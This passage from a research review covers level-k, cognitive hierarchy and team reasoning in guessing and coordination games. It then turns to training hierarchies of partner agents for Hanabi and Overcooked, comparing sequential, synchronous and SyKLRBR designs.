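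Another version kept the original costs but also paid the bonus to a player who asked for 20 when the other asked for 11. This made 20 slightly more attractive, and the share choosing it rose to 13 per cent of the 72 students. The share asking for 19 rose much more, from 12 per cent in the basic game to 47 per cent, while only 10 per cent asked for 17. Arad and Rubinstein think that students expected more people to choose 20 and so asked for 19 to undercut them.

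Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop after three steps because they don't expect others to take more than two. Camerer and colleagues had pointed to working memory, but each new step in this game only requires remembering the last answer and subtracting one. If Arad and Rubinstein are right, a person's level depends partly on their beliefs about other people, and the same person might take more steps against someone they thought was cleverer.

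Other researchers have replicated the basic result, although choices in closely related games have also contradicted the level-k model. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter again found limited depth of reasoning, even when people played repeatedly. Under time pressure, however, choices moved closer to equilibrium, where requests are mostly lower than the ones people usually make. Lindner and Sutter suggest that time pressure makes people choose intuitively and makes the high amounts less attractive. This is more plausible than hurried players reasoning more deeply, which counting steps down from 20 would imply.

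### The spread behind 1.5

The most quoted average, 1.5 steps, comes from Camerer and colleagues, who fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to many existing experiments. Across their 24 guessing-game data sets, the estimated average number of steps, τ, ranges from 0 to 4.9, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30.

Some of this spread reflects who was playing. In standard guessing games with a target of two-thirds, the estimated average was 1.0 steps for 20 chief executives, 1.1 for 33 people aged about eighty and 1.6 for American high school students. Portfolio managers averaged 2.8 and game theorists 3.7. The number of players may matter as well. Caltech students averaged 3.0 steps in large groups but 1.8 in groups of three, though the margins of error overlap.

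Higher stakes also went with more steps. When the researchers raised the prize money from $1 to $4 per person per round, the estimated average rose from 2.0 to 4.9 in their table (2.5 to 5.0 in their text). Only 14 people played for the higher stakes, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. These games also had an equilibrium of 72, in the middle of the range, and each step of reasoning moved the guess only a little, so players needed many steps to get near it. An average of 4.9 therefore doesn't mean these players thought harder than the game theorists did.

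For 60 other games, mostly small matrix games, the median estimate was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. A single estimate can mislead here too. In three of the games from Stahl and Wilson's experiment, people often chose an equilibrium action that no number of steps of reasoning leads to. The model fit each of these games best with τ = 0, as if everyone had chosen at random. Camerer and colleagues left these three games out when they estimated one average for that experiment, which was 1.54 without them and 0 with them.

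They also mention unpublished estimates below 1 for signalling games, where one player's action reveals some of that player's private information. They suggest that interpreting a signal while also guessing how deeply its sender reasons takes up working memory. Hanabi players do much the same when they interpret a hint, so 1.5 may be too high for beginners.

### Whether depth belongs to the person

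If each person reasoned to a fixed depth, researchers could measure that depth in one game and use it to predict the person's choices in another. To test this, Georganas and colleagues had the same people play four "undercutting" games, presented as payoff tables, and six of the guessing games designed by Costa-Gomes and Crawford.

In the undercutting games, people's levels were moderately stable, and someone who reasoned more deeply than another person in one game usually did so in the next. In the guessing games, a person's level in one game did not predict their level in another. Georganas and colleagues also found no correlation between people's levels in the two families of games. Quizzes on strategic reasoning and general intelligence did not predict people's levels either, apart from a weak link between level-1 play and poor short-term memory.

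Many participants in the guessing games may not have been reasoning in steps. In one variation, Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs so that one guess was best whatever the partner did. Anyone at level 1 or above should choose that guess, but very few people did, and overall behaviour barely changed.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford's participants had followed the level-k predictions much more closely in the same kind of game. They had also received longer instructions and passed through a test that required them to calculate their own and their partner's best responses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that this preparation prompted some people to reason in steps. They think of level-k reasoning as one of several rules of thumb that people use when a game's presentation suggests it. If so, a tutorial could change how people play with an artificial partner.

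Earlier studies seemed to find more stable levels, but their tests were easier to pass. Stahl and Wilson estimated each person's type from nine games and checked it against the other three. They counted 35 of their 48 participants as stable, but a person qualified if the original type had a probability of at least 15 per cent based on those three games. In another experiment that Georganas and colleagues review, people played 22 similar games, and their average level in the first half explained 37 per cent of the variation in their average level in the second half. Levels also rose with practice.

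Georganas and colleagues also tested whether people adjust to their opponent. Everyone played each game against a random participant, against the participant with the highest quiz score and against the one with the lowest. Some people changed their choices against the highest scorer, which supports Arad and Rubinstein's view that people's beliefs about others limit how deeply they reason. But neither quiz scores nor levels predicted who would adjust, so a designer could not tell in advance which people would reason further with a partner they considered clever.

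The sophistication of people's first choices in a game may also be a poor predictor of how sophisticated their play is once they can learn from experience. *Naivete and Sophistication in Initial and Repeated Play in Games* reports no correlation between the two.

### Choosing a mix of partners

For a first encounter with an unfamiliar game, a designer can use these experiments to set the share of an agent's training partners at each level. The table below compares the distributions, counting only people at levels 1 to 3. The last row starts from a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5 steps, then removes level 0 and the levels above 3.

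| Source | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Crawford, most careful count | 66% | 32% | 2% | 1.4 |
| 11–20 game, basic version | 16% | 41% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 11–20 game, bonus for 20 against 11 | 59% | 28% | 13% | 1.5 |
| 11–20 game, equal cost for each step | 57% | 30% | 13% | 1.6 |
| Poisson with τ = 1.5 | 47% | 35% | 18% | 1.7 |

In four of the five rows, level 1 is the most common and level 3 the least common. The basic 11–20 game reverses that order, even though its participants came from the same pool as those in the other two versions of the game. A small rule change can therefore shift the distribution too much for a designer to safely ignore.

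Given the students' choices in the basic game, asking for 17 earned the most on average, 23 shekels. An agent that learned to ask for 17 and then met the students who played for the extra bonus would earn 21.4 shekels, when it could have earned 27.4 by asking for 18. Training with several mixes of levels would make an agent less dependent on one estimate. The mixes should include some partners at level 3, but the experiments give little reason to add many above that unless the agent is meant for unusually skilled people.

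The training mix also needs partners who do not reason in levels, and a random level 0 is a poor substitute for them. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, 45 people matched no type closely. For 31 of them, less than 20 per cent of their guesses were ones that could never be best, compared with the 38 per cent expected from random guessing. Most of these people evidently had some idea of what they were doing, even though the researchers could not identify their rule.

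A fixed mix of levels suits the first meeting better than later ones, because people begin to respond to their partner's past choices, as they did in Nagel's later rounds. The guessing games and the 11–20 game also reward players for anticipating others and choosing something different. In a cooperative game, players may instead look for a choice that both would recognise.

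## Whether people reason in steps when they want to coordinate

People who want to cooperate do best when their partner can predict them, so reasoning depths measured in games where players try to outguess each other may not apply when they want to coordinate. In one-off coordination games, people sometimes choose as level-k predicts, and sometimes as if they had asked what would be best for the pair and then done their part. Which they do seems to depend more on the game than on the person.

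### Two explanations of focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling informally asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone without a prior arrangement (described in *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule, 2017). The most common answer was Grand Central Station. Economists call an option a focal point when it stands out and each player can expect the other to notice that it does.

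Level-k theory can explain focal points if level 0 is drawn to whatever stands out, such as Grand Central for people trying to meet in New York. Level 1 expects this and goes there to match, level 2 matches level 1, and so on. Every level makes the same choice, so a researcher who sees someone go to Grand Central can't tell how many steps of reasoning they took.

The rival explanation is team reasoning. Each player asks "what should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the pair, and plays their own part in it. They do not start by predicting their partner. In a common-payoff game where the actions a and b earn both players u(a, b), the difference is this:

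- **Best responder.** Form a belief q(b) about the partner's action, then choose the a that maximises Σ_b q(b) u(a, b).
- **Team reasoner.** Find the pair (a\*, b\*) that maximises u(a, b), then play a\*.

A team reasoner also has to discard plans that two strangers could not carry out. If matching on each of three options gives payoffs of 10, 10 and 9, the plan "choose a 10" works only half the time and has an expected payoff of 5, so choosing the 9 is better. Other-Play, the training method that relabels interchangeable options, relies on the same principle.

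One way to compare the explanations is to test what stands out to people who have nobody to coordinate with. In an earlier experiment that Bardsley and Ule review, people who had to name the same whole number as a partner tended to say 1, but 1 was not the most common answer among people who could name any number they liked. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, found similar differences between free choices and coordinating choices. People's guesses about what would stand out to others also differed from what people chose when coordinating, although a level-1 player should give the same answer to both questions. Given Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, people trying to match most often chose Ford, the only ordinary brand. But the salience version of the cognitive hierarchy did well in many other games. Of the paper's two experiments, one strongly supported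 team reasoning and the other supported the cognitive hierarchy.

### A game with a price for missing

Bardsley and Ule tested team reasoning against the more common version of level-k, in which level 0 chooses at random. In their game, two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount; otherwise, both lose the larger number.

The best joint plan is obviously for both to say 10. Against a random partner, however, naming n earns on average

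(5n − n² − 110) / 20,

which is −5.2 for 2 or 3, −5.3 for 1 and −8 for 10. Level 1 therefore says 2 or 3. Anyone who expects a partner to say 2 or 3 should do the same, so all higher levels stay there too.

Of 44 people who played the game in Amsterdam, 64 per cent said 10 and only 7 per cent said 2 or 3. The same people also played a version in which they knew that a computer picked their partner's number at random. In that version 14 per cent said 10, so most of them had understood that 10 makes sense only with a partner who is trying to match. Only 11 per cent said 2 or 3. The most common choice was 1, which has a smaller prize than 2 and the same risk of each loss. A level-1 player by definition chooses the best reply to a random partner, and few of these people did, though the difference between 1 and 2 was worth only about five cents.

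Perhaps people said 10 just because it is a prominent number. Bardsley and Ule ran three further versions, with 90 new participants, in which the best number to match on was 7, 8 or 5. Participants had to work out the best number, in one version by calculating 8!/7!. About half of them chose it in each version, while 7, 4 and 25 per cent chose the number that a hierarchy built on random play predicts.

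These results are strong evidence against a random level 0. They are weaker evidence against level-k in general, because a level 0 that aimed for the biggest prize would also lead every higher level to the best number.

### When one player gains more

Team reasoning predicts people's choices much less well when the players' interests differ even slightly. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had University of Chicago students choose between the Sears Tower, a famous local landmark, and the AT&T Building. Students coordinated well when both players earned the same amount for matching on either building. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, report that students matched no more often than by chance when one player earned slightly more for matching on one building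 and the other player earned slightly more for matching on the other. A team reasoner could still have chosen the Sears Tower because it was the more famous building.

Crawford and colleagues explain the failure with a level 0 that picks the building that pays it more and uses the label only to break ties. Level 1 expects its partner to do the same, so it picks the partner's better building. Level 2 picks its own better building again, and higher levels continue to alternate. Two players therefore match only if one is at an odd level and the other at an even one. If a share q of people are at odd levels, that happens with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. The model can therefore explain coordination that is no better than chance, but not a later experiment by Isoni and colleagues, also reported by Faillo and colleagues, in which people with conflicting interests still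 matched more often than chance. They matched less often than people with equal payoffs, which team reasoning cannot explain.

Games with three options give clearer evidence. Crawford and colleagues drew the options as slices of a pie, with the third slice in a different colour. Faillo and colleagues gave 126 students in Trento 18 similar games with no colour differences and no feedback between games. Each cell below gives the payoffs to the first and second player if both choose that option. If they choose different options, both get nothing.

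| Experiment | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Share choosing option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 90% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 5, 5 | 83% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 7, 5 | 29% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 6, 7 | 7, 6 | 7, 5 | 7% |
| Faillo and colleagues | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 8, 7 | 2% |

Team reasoning predicts option 3 in every row, since strangers have no good way to choose between the first two. In the last row, option 3 pays the pair 15 in total. If both players instead pick at random between the other two, the pair gets 19 half the time, or 9.5 on average. Yet people reliably chose option 3 only where it paid both players the same.

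The other Trento games fit this pattern. In one, 69 per cent of players chose option 3, which was unequal but less so than the alternatives. In another, where option 3 was more unequal than the alternatives, 20 per cent chose it.

The two theories predicted about equally well overall. Faillo and colleagues used a lenient test, counting a prediction as correct if the share of players choosing option 3 differed from one third in the predicted direction. Level-k was correct in 12 of the 18 games and team reasoning in 11. In the nine games where the theories disagreed, level-k was correct in five and team reasoning in four. In two games, both theories predicted that option 3 would be popular, and it was not.

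Most of the students followed level-k in some games and team reasoning in others. Faillo and colleagues think that fewer than 10 per cent might be a separate type that always uses team reasoning.

### When the best plan looks like the worst option

In a common-payoff game nobody can earn more than their partner, so inequality gives people no reason to abandon the joint plan, but they may still fail to see what the plan is. In one of the Trento games, the options paid both players 10, 10 or 9, and significantly fewer than a third of students chose the option that paid 9.

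Bardsley and colleagues had already obtained mixed results from such games, including one with four options worth 10 and one worth 9. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the odd one out. In Nottingham, people chose all the options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. The researchers suspect that other tasks in the Amsterdam session had primed people to look for odd ones out. In a separate study, players sent each other written recommendations, and very few messages mentioned the difficulty of choosing between two identical options.

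The lever game has the same structure, and these experiments suggest that many people would not pull the 0.9 lever.

Even when people do choose the odd one out, they may not be team reasoning. Suppose the options are 10, 10, 10 and 9, and a player groups them as "any 10" and "the 9". If both players choose "any 10", they match a third of the time and earn 3.33 on average. If level 0 chooses between the two descriptions at random, level 1 prefers the 9, just as a team reasoner would. Bardsley and Ule point out that two research groups observed essentially the same behaviour in games with partly shaded discs, and that one took it as evidence for level-k and the other for team reasoning.

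### Reasoning about a machine

A person's choices in these games depend on how far they can reason and how far they expect the other player to reason. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) separates the two in a model where people behave as if they weighed the effort of thinking further against what it could earn them. If someone expects a machine to reason a different number of steps than a person would, they may appear to have a different depth with each.

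In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested this with the guessing game. In April 2024, 72 students played for a prize of £3, each trying to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Each student played once against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The number of students who guessed zero, the equilibrium, rose from 3 to 11.

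Six of those 11 explained that the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate so that all three players could share the prize, and one expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. This is strange to expect because if all three players chose the same number, they would split the prize equally, but the total would still be £3. Some people apparently assume that a language model is cooperative even when the players have nothing to gain together.

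The size of the effect is uncertain. Everyone played against people first, so some students may have guessed lower against the models only because they had thought about the game for longer. To check this, Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that began with the game against people. The gap between the average guesses shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant, while the rise in zero guesses remained but was only marginally significant. The instructions also described the opponents as "advanced language models", which may have led students to expect sophisticated play. Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute much of the shift to students with strong strategic reasoning, but their figures for this group are inconsistent. One passage implies that it included four of the 11, and another implies at least six.

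Both models guessed 50, the average guess of a random level 0. The students who expected the models to reason all the way to zero badly overestimated them, but this did not hurt the students' results, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. In a cooperative game, a mistake like that would hurt both players. The two models are long out of date, so their guesses are weak evidence about current systems, and people's expectations may also have changed.

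In Bardsley and Ule's second experiment, participants played with each other and then with a computer that chose their partner's number. They knew that the computer would pick the number that paid the most if both players chose it. Of the 90 participants, 44 chose this number with a human partner and 44 chose it with the computer, so the main obstacle was probably working out the best number, not doubt about what the partner would do. People were a little more cautious with each other, since 26 of the 35 who changed their choice had named a lower number with the human partner. The computer was choosing on behalf of another participant, who received the winnings. People might not think of themselves as part of a team with a machine if nobody receives its winnings.

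In each of these experiments, people's expectations depended partly on how the instructions described the machine. A designer who wants to know how deeply people will reason with an artificial partner should therefore test them with that partner, and describe it in the same words that later users will see.

### What best responders leave out

If team reasoning explains much of how people coordinate, a training population made only of best responders can lack the most common kind of human partner. In Bardsley and Ule's first game, an agent trained with a hierarchy built on random play would choose 2 or 3. Most of the 44 participants chose 10, so when paired with them this agent would lose at least 6.8 points per game on average, while an agent that chose 10 would win 2.7 points.

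The same problem arises in the two-player stag hunt when the safe option is worth 0.6. If level 0 chooses at random, every higher level takes the safe option, so an agent trained only with those levels would never meet a partner who takes the risky one, as a team reasoner does.

Designers could add team reasoners by including partners trained with Other-Play, but those partners would be better than people at spotting the odd one out. The experiments also support keeping some best responders. Because the same person may use either kind of reasoning depending on the game, designers would have to set the mix of the two separately for each task.

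It is unclear how far these findings apply to Hanabi, because the experiments involved single, simultaneous choices, whereas Hanabi players see each other's moves and exchange hints. A person who asks what a hint should mean for both players could decide immediately that it marks a playable card, but a hierarchy that starts from random play reaches that reading only at about level 3. An agent that judged the person's depth of reasoning by their moves would then credit them with several steps they never took.

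## Training a hierarchy of partners for Hanabi

Researchers build a hierarchy of Hanabi partners by starting with a player that moves at random and training each new agent to score well with the agents below it. An attempt published in 2020 had poor results. A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers got much better results, partly by training all the levels at the same time.

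### The 2020 attempt

Hu and colleagues tried both kinds of hierarchy while looking for a way to prevent private codes. They trained ten levels of level-k agents and five levels of a cognitive hierarchy, finishing each level before starting the next, and repeated this from three random starting points. The usual training reward takes away all of a team's points when it loses its third life. A team with a random player nearly always loses all three lives, so they removed the penalty.

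The table gives the average score when two agents of the same level, but from different runs, played together.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | 0.73 | 0.50 | 2.99 | 1.71 | 6.14 | 2.08 | 6.28 | 1.82 | 6.87 | 2.05 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 2.48 | 2.04 | | | | | |

These are very poor scores for a game with a maximum of 25. The agents didn't do well with copies of themselves either. The best level-k agents averaged 10.26, and the level-5 agents of the cognitive hierarchy averaged 7.22.

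The level-k scores also zigzag, with every odd level above 1 scoring higher than the even levels on either side. This is possibly because successive levels specialised, with level 1 learning mainly to play cards and level 2 mainly to give hints. Two agents that mainly give hints will score badly together. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the zigzag did not appear in the later work.

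The cognitive hierarchy was also slow to train. Five levels took several days, while the group's other agents needed less than 20 hours on the same hardware to reach 23 points in self-play. Hu and colleagues decided that hierarchies were unsuitable for a game as complicated as Hanabi, but added that their results did not prove the approach hopeless.

The researchers also trained two separate populations of four agents each, in which the agents played in random pairs and all learned at once. Agents averaged about 23.5 points within their own population and about 20 in cross-play with the other. The two populations had given colour hints quite different meanings. They scored well together only because they seldom used colour hints, so the cross-play score hid this difference. The researchers thought people would find these agents hard to play with.

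### Training a single level

Cui and colleagues returned to hierarchies in a 2021 NeurIPS paper. Their method turns each level into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns by trial and error from the points it earns. The agent treats its partner's moves as part of the game, like the order of the deck.

They used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates a value Q(τ, u) for each possible move u, given the history τ of everything the player has seen and done. This value is the number of points the team can expect to score from then on if the player makes that move and continues to play well. The agent normally makes the move with the highest value.

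Training one level goes as follows:

1. The computer runs 6,400 games at once between the agent and its partner. The agent occasionally makes a random move in order to explore, up to 10 per cent of the time in some games and almost never in others.
2. The computer stores each finished game in a memory that holds 131,072 of them.
3. The training program draws 128 stored games at a time, favouring those in which the network's estimates were furthest off.
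4. For each move, it compares the estimate Q(τₜ, uₜ) with a target based on what happened next:

   rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³ max_u Q(τₜ₊₃, u).

Here r is the reward after each move, and γ = 0.999 makes later points count slightly less.
5. It adjusts the network to bring the estimate closer to the target, then draws more games and repeats.

Level 1 averages 0.03 points with the random level 0 partner, which keeps losing lives. Level 1 can still learn because the team earns a point each time it adds a card to a stack, so the agent is rewarded for a good play long before its partner loses the last life.

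The network also has a memory of earlier moves in the game. An agent trained with several kinds of partner can use this memory to work out which kind it is playing with and adapt.

### Four ways to arrange the partners

Cui and colleagues compared four designs, each built on this procedure.

- **Sequential level-k.** Level 1 trains with level 0 for 24 hours and then stops learning. Level 2 trains with the frozen level 1 for the next 24 hours, and so on up to level 5.
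- **Synchronous level-k.** Each level still trains only with the level below, but all five train at once for 24 hours. After every 50 updates, each machine sends its current network to a central server and fetches the latest version of its partner.
- **Synchronous cognitive hierarchy.** All levels train at once, and each plays with a mixture of the levels below it.
- **SyKLRBR.** The name stands for synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response. It adds a sixth agent to the synchronous level-k design. This agent trains alongside the others and plays with a mixture of all of them, and it is the one that researchers use once training is over.

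Synchronous training cuts the wait from five days to one, but it doesn't save much computing because it uses five machines for one day instead of one machine for five days.

The two mixtures differ greatly. In SyKLRBR, the share of games with a partner at level j of a five-level hierarchy is

e⁻¹ / (5 − j)!,

which is largest for the top two levels and falls quickly below them. In the cognitive hierarchy, the weights favour the lower levels, as they do in models of people. The table shows the shares that Cui and colleagues list for the SyKLRBR agent and for level 5 of the cognitive hierarchy.

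| Partner's level | Cognitive hierarchy, level 5 | SyKLRBR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | under 1% |
| 1 | 37% | 1% |
| 2 | 37% | 6% |
| 3 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 6% | 37% |
| 5 | none | 37% |

The listed shares for the cognitive hierarchy don't quite match its stated formula, a Poisson distribution with an average of 2 that leaves out level 0. That formula would give 33, 33, 22 and 11 per cent for levels 1 to 4. With either set of shares, at least two-thirds of the partners come from levels 1 and 2.

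### Partners from other runs

Cui and colleagues trained each design five times and then swapped partners between runs. The table shows how agents at each level scored with partners from the level below, first with the partner they had trained with and then with partners from the other four runs.

| Level | Sequential, own partner | Sequential, other runs | Synchronous, own partner | Synchronous, other runs |
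|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 6.66 | 7.15 | 9.95 | 9.81 |
| 3 | 17.99 | 12.62 | 19.27 | 18.85 |
| 4 | 21.41 | 15.48 | 22.61 | 22.45 |
| 5 | 22.77 | 17.04 | 23.47 | 23.16 |

At level 5, swapping partners cost the sequential agents 5.7 points and the synchronous agents only 0.3.

The sequential agents lost nothing from the swap at level 2, but lost between 5 and 6 points at every level from 3 upwards. This is probably because level 1, trained with a random partner, had no conventions for level 2 to learn. Level 2 was the first to have a partner that could act on its hints. Level 3 could learn to read any arbitrary habits in how level 2 gave those hints, but a level-3 agent from another run would misread them.

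Most of the drop in score at level 5 came from games in which the agents lost all three lives, which score zero. Sequential agents lost all three lives in 0.4 per cent of games with their own level-4 partners and in 19.8 per cent with level-4 agents from other runs. If they had done as well as usual in the remaining games, their average would still have fallen to about 18.3, so these zero scores account for more than three-quarters of the drop. The corresponding rates for synchronous agents were 0.4 and 0.6 per cent.

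The 19.8 per cent figure has a margin of plus or minus 18 points. With so few runs, a handful of very bad pairings could have produced much of it. The rate for synchronous agents is more certain, at 0.6 per cent plus or minus 0.3.

Cui and colleagues examined the values the agents' networks had estimated for each move just before the team lost its last life. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the network gave the fatal play a positive value and gave negative values to hints and discards, which cannot lose a life. A misread hint could explain the positive value, but it is harder to see why it would make every safe move look harmful. The researchers concluded that the agents were in situations unlike those they had trained on, where their estimates were unreliable.

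When two sequential level-5 agents from different runs played together, they averaged 17.17 points, compared with 6.14 in the 2020 attempt. The synchronous agents averaged 22.14, so about two-thirds of the improvement since 2020 came from something other than synchronous training. The later team used a different network and apparently kept the penalty for losing all lives, but did not test which of their changes mattered.

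### Why changing partners help

In sequential training, the level-5 agent trains for all 24 hours with the same level-4 agent and can learn all its peculiarities. In synchronous training, the level-4 agent is also still learning, so it keeps changing. Cui and colleagues argue that this acts like regularisation, meaning methods that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.

A changing partner is less predictable than a fixed one. Suppose that in some situation, one version of the partner always hints a colour and a later version always hints a rank. Each version is completely predictable, but over the whole of training the agent sees each hint half the time. In general, if H measures the randomness of a policy and πᵗ is the partner's policy at time t, then

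H(average of πᵗ over time) ≥ average of H(πᵗ) over time.

An unpredictable partner's moves also reveal less. Take a code in which a red hint means "play your second card", and suppose that this card is playable 30 per cent of the time. An early version of the partner gives red hints 90 per cent of the time when the card is playable and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. After a red hint, the probability that the card is playable is

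(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79,

so playing it is usually right. If a later version has the opposite habit, an agent that learns equally from both will find red hints just as common when the card is playable as when it isn't. The probability stays at 0.3. The agent gains nothing by learning the code and has to go by what the hint literally says.

Cui and colleagues tested part of this argument with belief models, networks that learn to infer hidden cards from a player's behaviour. They trained one on the final version of level 1 and another on a set of ten versions saved during training. Cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the right answer, was 1.58 for the first model and 1.70 for the second, each with a margin of error of 0.01. If these are natural-log units per card, as is usual, the difference is like guessing among 5.5 equally likely cards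 instead of 4.9.

Partners that change during training also lead the agent into a wider variety of positions, so an unfamiliar partner is less likely to produce a position unlike any the agent has seen.

The belief test supports the claim that a changing partner's moves are less informative, but it covers only level 1 and doesn't measure how much this contributed to the better scores. Researchers could separate the two effects by training an agent with a frozen partner that sometimes moves at random, which would widen the range of positions while leaving most of the partner's code in place.

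Cui and colleagues also say, loosely, that all levels begin close to random, because an untrained network gives every move a similar value. That would be true if agents chose moves with probabilities based on those values. Agents that nearly always take the highest-valued move would instead begin with arbitrary habits, although these would soon change.

By the end of training, the higher levels change little, so an agent could in principle still learn its partner's remaining habits. Perhaps it would gain little by then, since the agents already cooperate well using the literal meaning of hints. Swapping partners reduces performance only slightly, which suggests that the synchronous agents learned few such habits.

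### Why the cognitive hierarchy did worse

The cognitive hierarchy was the weaker of the two synchronous designs in Hanabi, although economists often prefer it to level-k as a model of people. Its five levels averaged 4.33, 15.79, 19.51, 20.57 and 21.42 points when paired with agents of the same level from other runs. The gains were small after level 3.

Cui and colleagues give two likely reasons. The first is that most of a level-5 agent's partners still come from levels 1 and 2, so it gets little practice with good players. They compare its performance to that of level 3 in the synchronous level-k design. This comparison understates its performance a little, since level 5 of the cognitive hierarchy scored slightly above even level 4 of that design in cross-play.

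The second reason is that low-level partners make hints less useful. Level 1 learned with a random partner that ignored its hints, so it had no reason to give good ones. Suppose that a hinted card is playable 30 per cent of the time if the hint comes from level 1, and 90 per cent of the time if it comes from a higher level. With 37 per cent of partners at level 1, the overall chance is

0.37 × 0.3 + 0.63 × 0.9 = 0.68.

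An agent that plays the card would lose a life about one time in three. With the SyKLRBR mixture, in which levels 0 and 1 together make up less than 2 per cent of partners, the chance that the card is playable would be about 0.89. These numbers are invented. A network with a memory could partly compensate by recognising a weak partner from its earlier moves.

The problem affects giving hints as well as receiving them. A level-1 partner plays a card only when the literal information about it is good enough, so a single hint whose purpose the partner must guess often wastes a token. This gives the agent less reason to hint.

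Training with a mixture of partners isn't harmful in itself, since the SyKLRBR agent also did so and scored higher. The mixture weights probably explain the difference, but the partners also differed, because the lower levels of the cognitive hierarchy had themselves trained with mixtures.

The experiments with people don't justify copying their distribution of levels into a Hanabi hierarchy, because levels are defined differently for trained agents. A person who reasons one step in a guessing game understands the rules and wants to win, but a trained level-1 Hanabi agent scores about 4 points with its own copy. The agent's level is the number of training stages above a random player, and we can infer little from it about which people would play like the agent.

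### Scores with unfamiliar partners

Cui and colleagues also paired their agents with three partners outside the hierarchies. Clone Bot, the human proxy, imitates players from Board Game Arena. Rank Bot nearly always points out a playable card by its rank. If the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and its partner draws the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3" to tell the partner to play the card. It learned to do this through training with Other-Play.

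Color Bot does the same with colours. This behaviour was harder to produce, so the researchers had to give the bot an extra 0.25 points for each colour hint. Once it had learned the behaviour, they removed the bonus and trained it for another 24 hours.

The table compares the top agent of each design with agents from two earlier methods, Other-Play and off-belief learning.

| Method | Own copy | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
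|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential level-k | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Synchronous cognitive hierarchy | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| Synchronous level-k | 22.29 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |

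When paired with Clone Bot, the three synchronous designs scored higher than the sequential one, and SyKLRBR scored highest. In the synchronous level-k hierarchy, scores with Clone Bot rose at every level, from 3.70 at level 1 to 15.86 at level 5.

Other-Play and synchronous level-k had almost the same cross-play score, but Other-Play scored about half as much with Clone Bot. It scored 4.05 with Color Bot, presumably because Other-Play agents tend to give rank hints and misread a partner that relies on colours. Agents from separate training runs can coordinate well with each other and still share a habit that other players lack.

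SyKLRBR had the highest score with Clone Bot at the time, 0.59 points above off-belief learning. Off-belief learning did better in cross-play and much better with Color Bot, but unlike the hierarchies, it needs access to the game's simulator during training.

SyKLRBR's advantage over synchronous level-k may not come from its mixture of partners. SyKLRBR adds an agent after five others, so that agent is in effect a sixth level. Going from level 4 to level 5 raised the score with Clone Bot by 1.77 points, and the SyKLRBR agent added another 0.73. An ordinary level-6 agent might have added as much, but Cui and colleagues did not train one.

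The design also has a flaw that none of these variants fixes. Each level trains with the level below but then serves as the training partner of the level above. Level 4, for example, learns to play with level 3 and may respond badly to level 5's better moves. Cui and colleagues suggest this as a question for later research.

All these results come from five runs of each design in a single game, two-player Hanabi. The human proxy was a clone, and no live players took part. A hierarchy that starts with grounded information may also miss much of what experienced people do. In the human games that *The Convention Gap* analysed, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information alone.

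### A test in Overcooked

Hanabi players take turns and exchange hints with a literal meaning, while Overcooked players do neither. Two cooks move around a small kitchen at the same time, put ingredients in a pot, collect the cooked food on a plate and serve it. They share the points for each meal.

In *Training human-AI agent in Overcooked*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Vos (2022) applied SyKLRBR to two kitchens. In the "cramped room", either cook can make a meal alone, and the main difficulty is staying out of each other's way. In "forced coordination", neither cook can serve a meal without the other. An untrained agent rarely completes a meal, so Vos also rewarded the intermediate steps at first and gradually withdrew those rewards.

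In the cramped room, he compared SyKLRBR with self-play and population-based training, in which a group of agents learn together. Each pair played 40 games.

| Training method | Own copy | Human proxy | Average with other types of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyKLRBR | 123.3 | 106.9 | 107.3 |
| Population-based training | 155.0 | 89.2 | 112.4 |
| Self-play | 199.2 | 100.7 | 109.1 |

Of the three methods, SyKLRBR had the lowest average with unfamiliar partners but the highest score with the human proxy. It was also the most consistent across partner types, with averages from 91 to 120, while the averages for the other two methods ranged from about 90 to 147. Without margins of error, it's hard to tell how much of this is due to chance.

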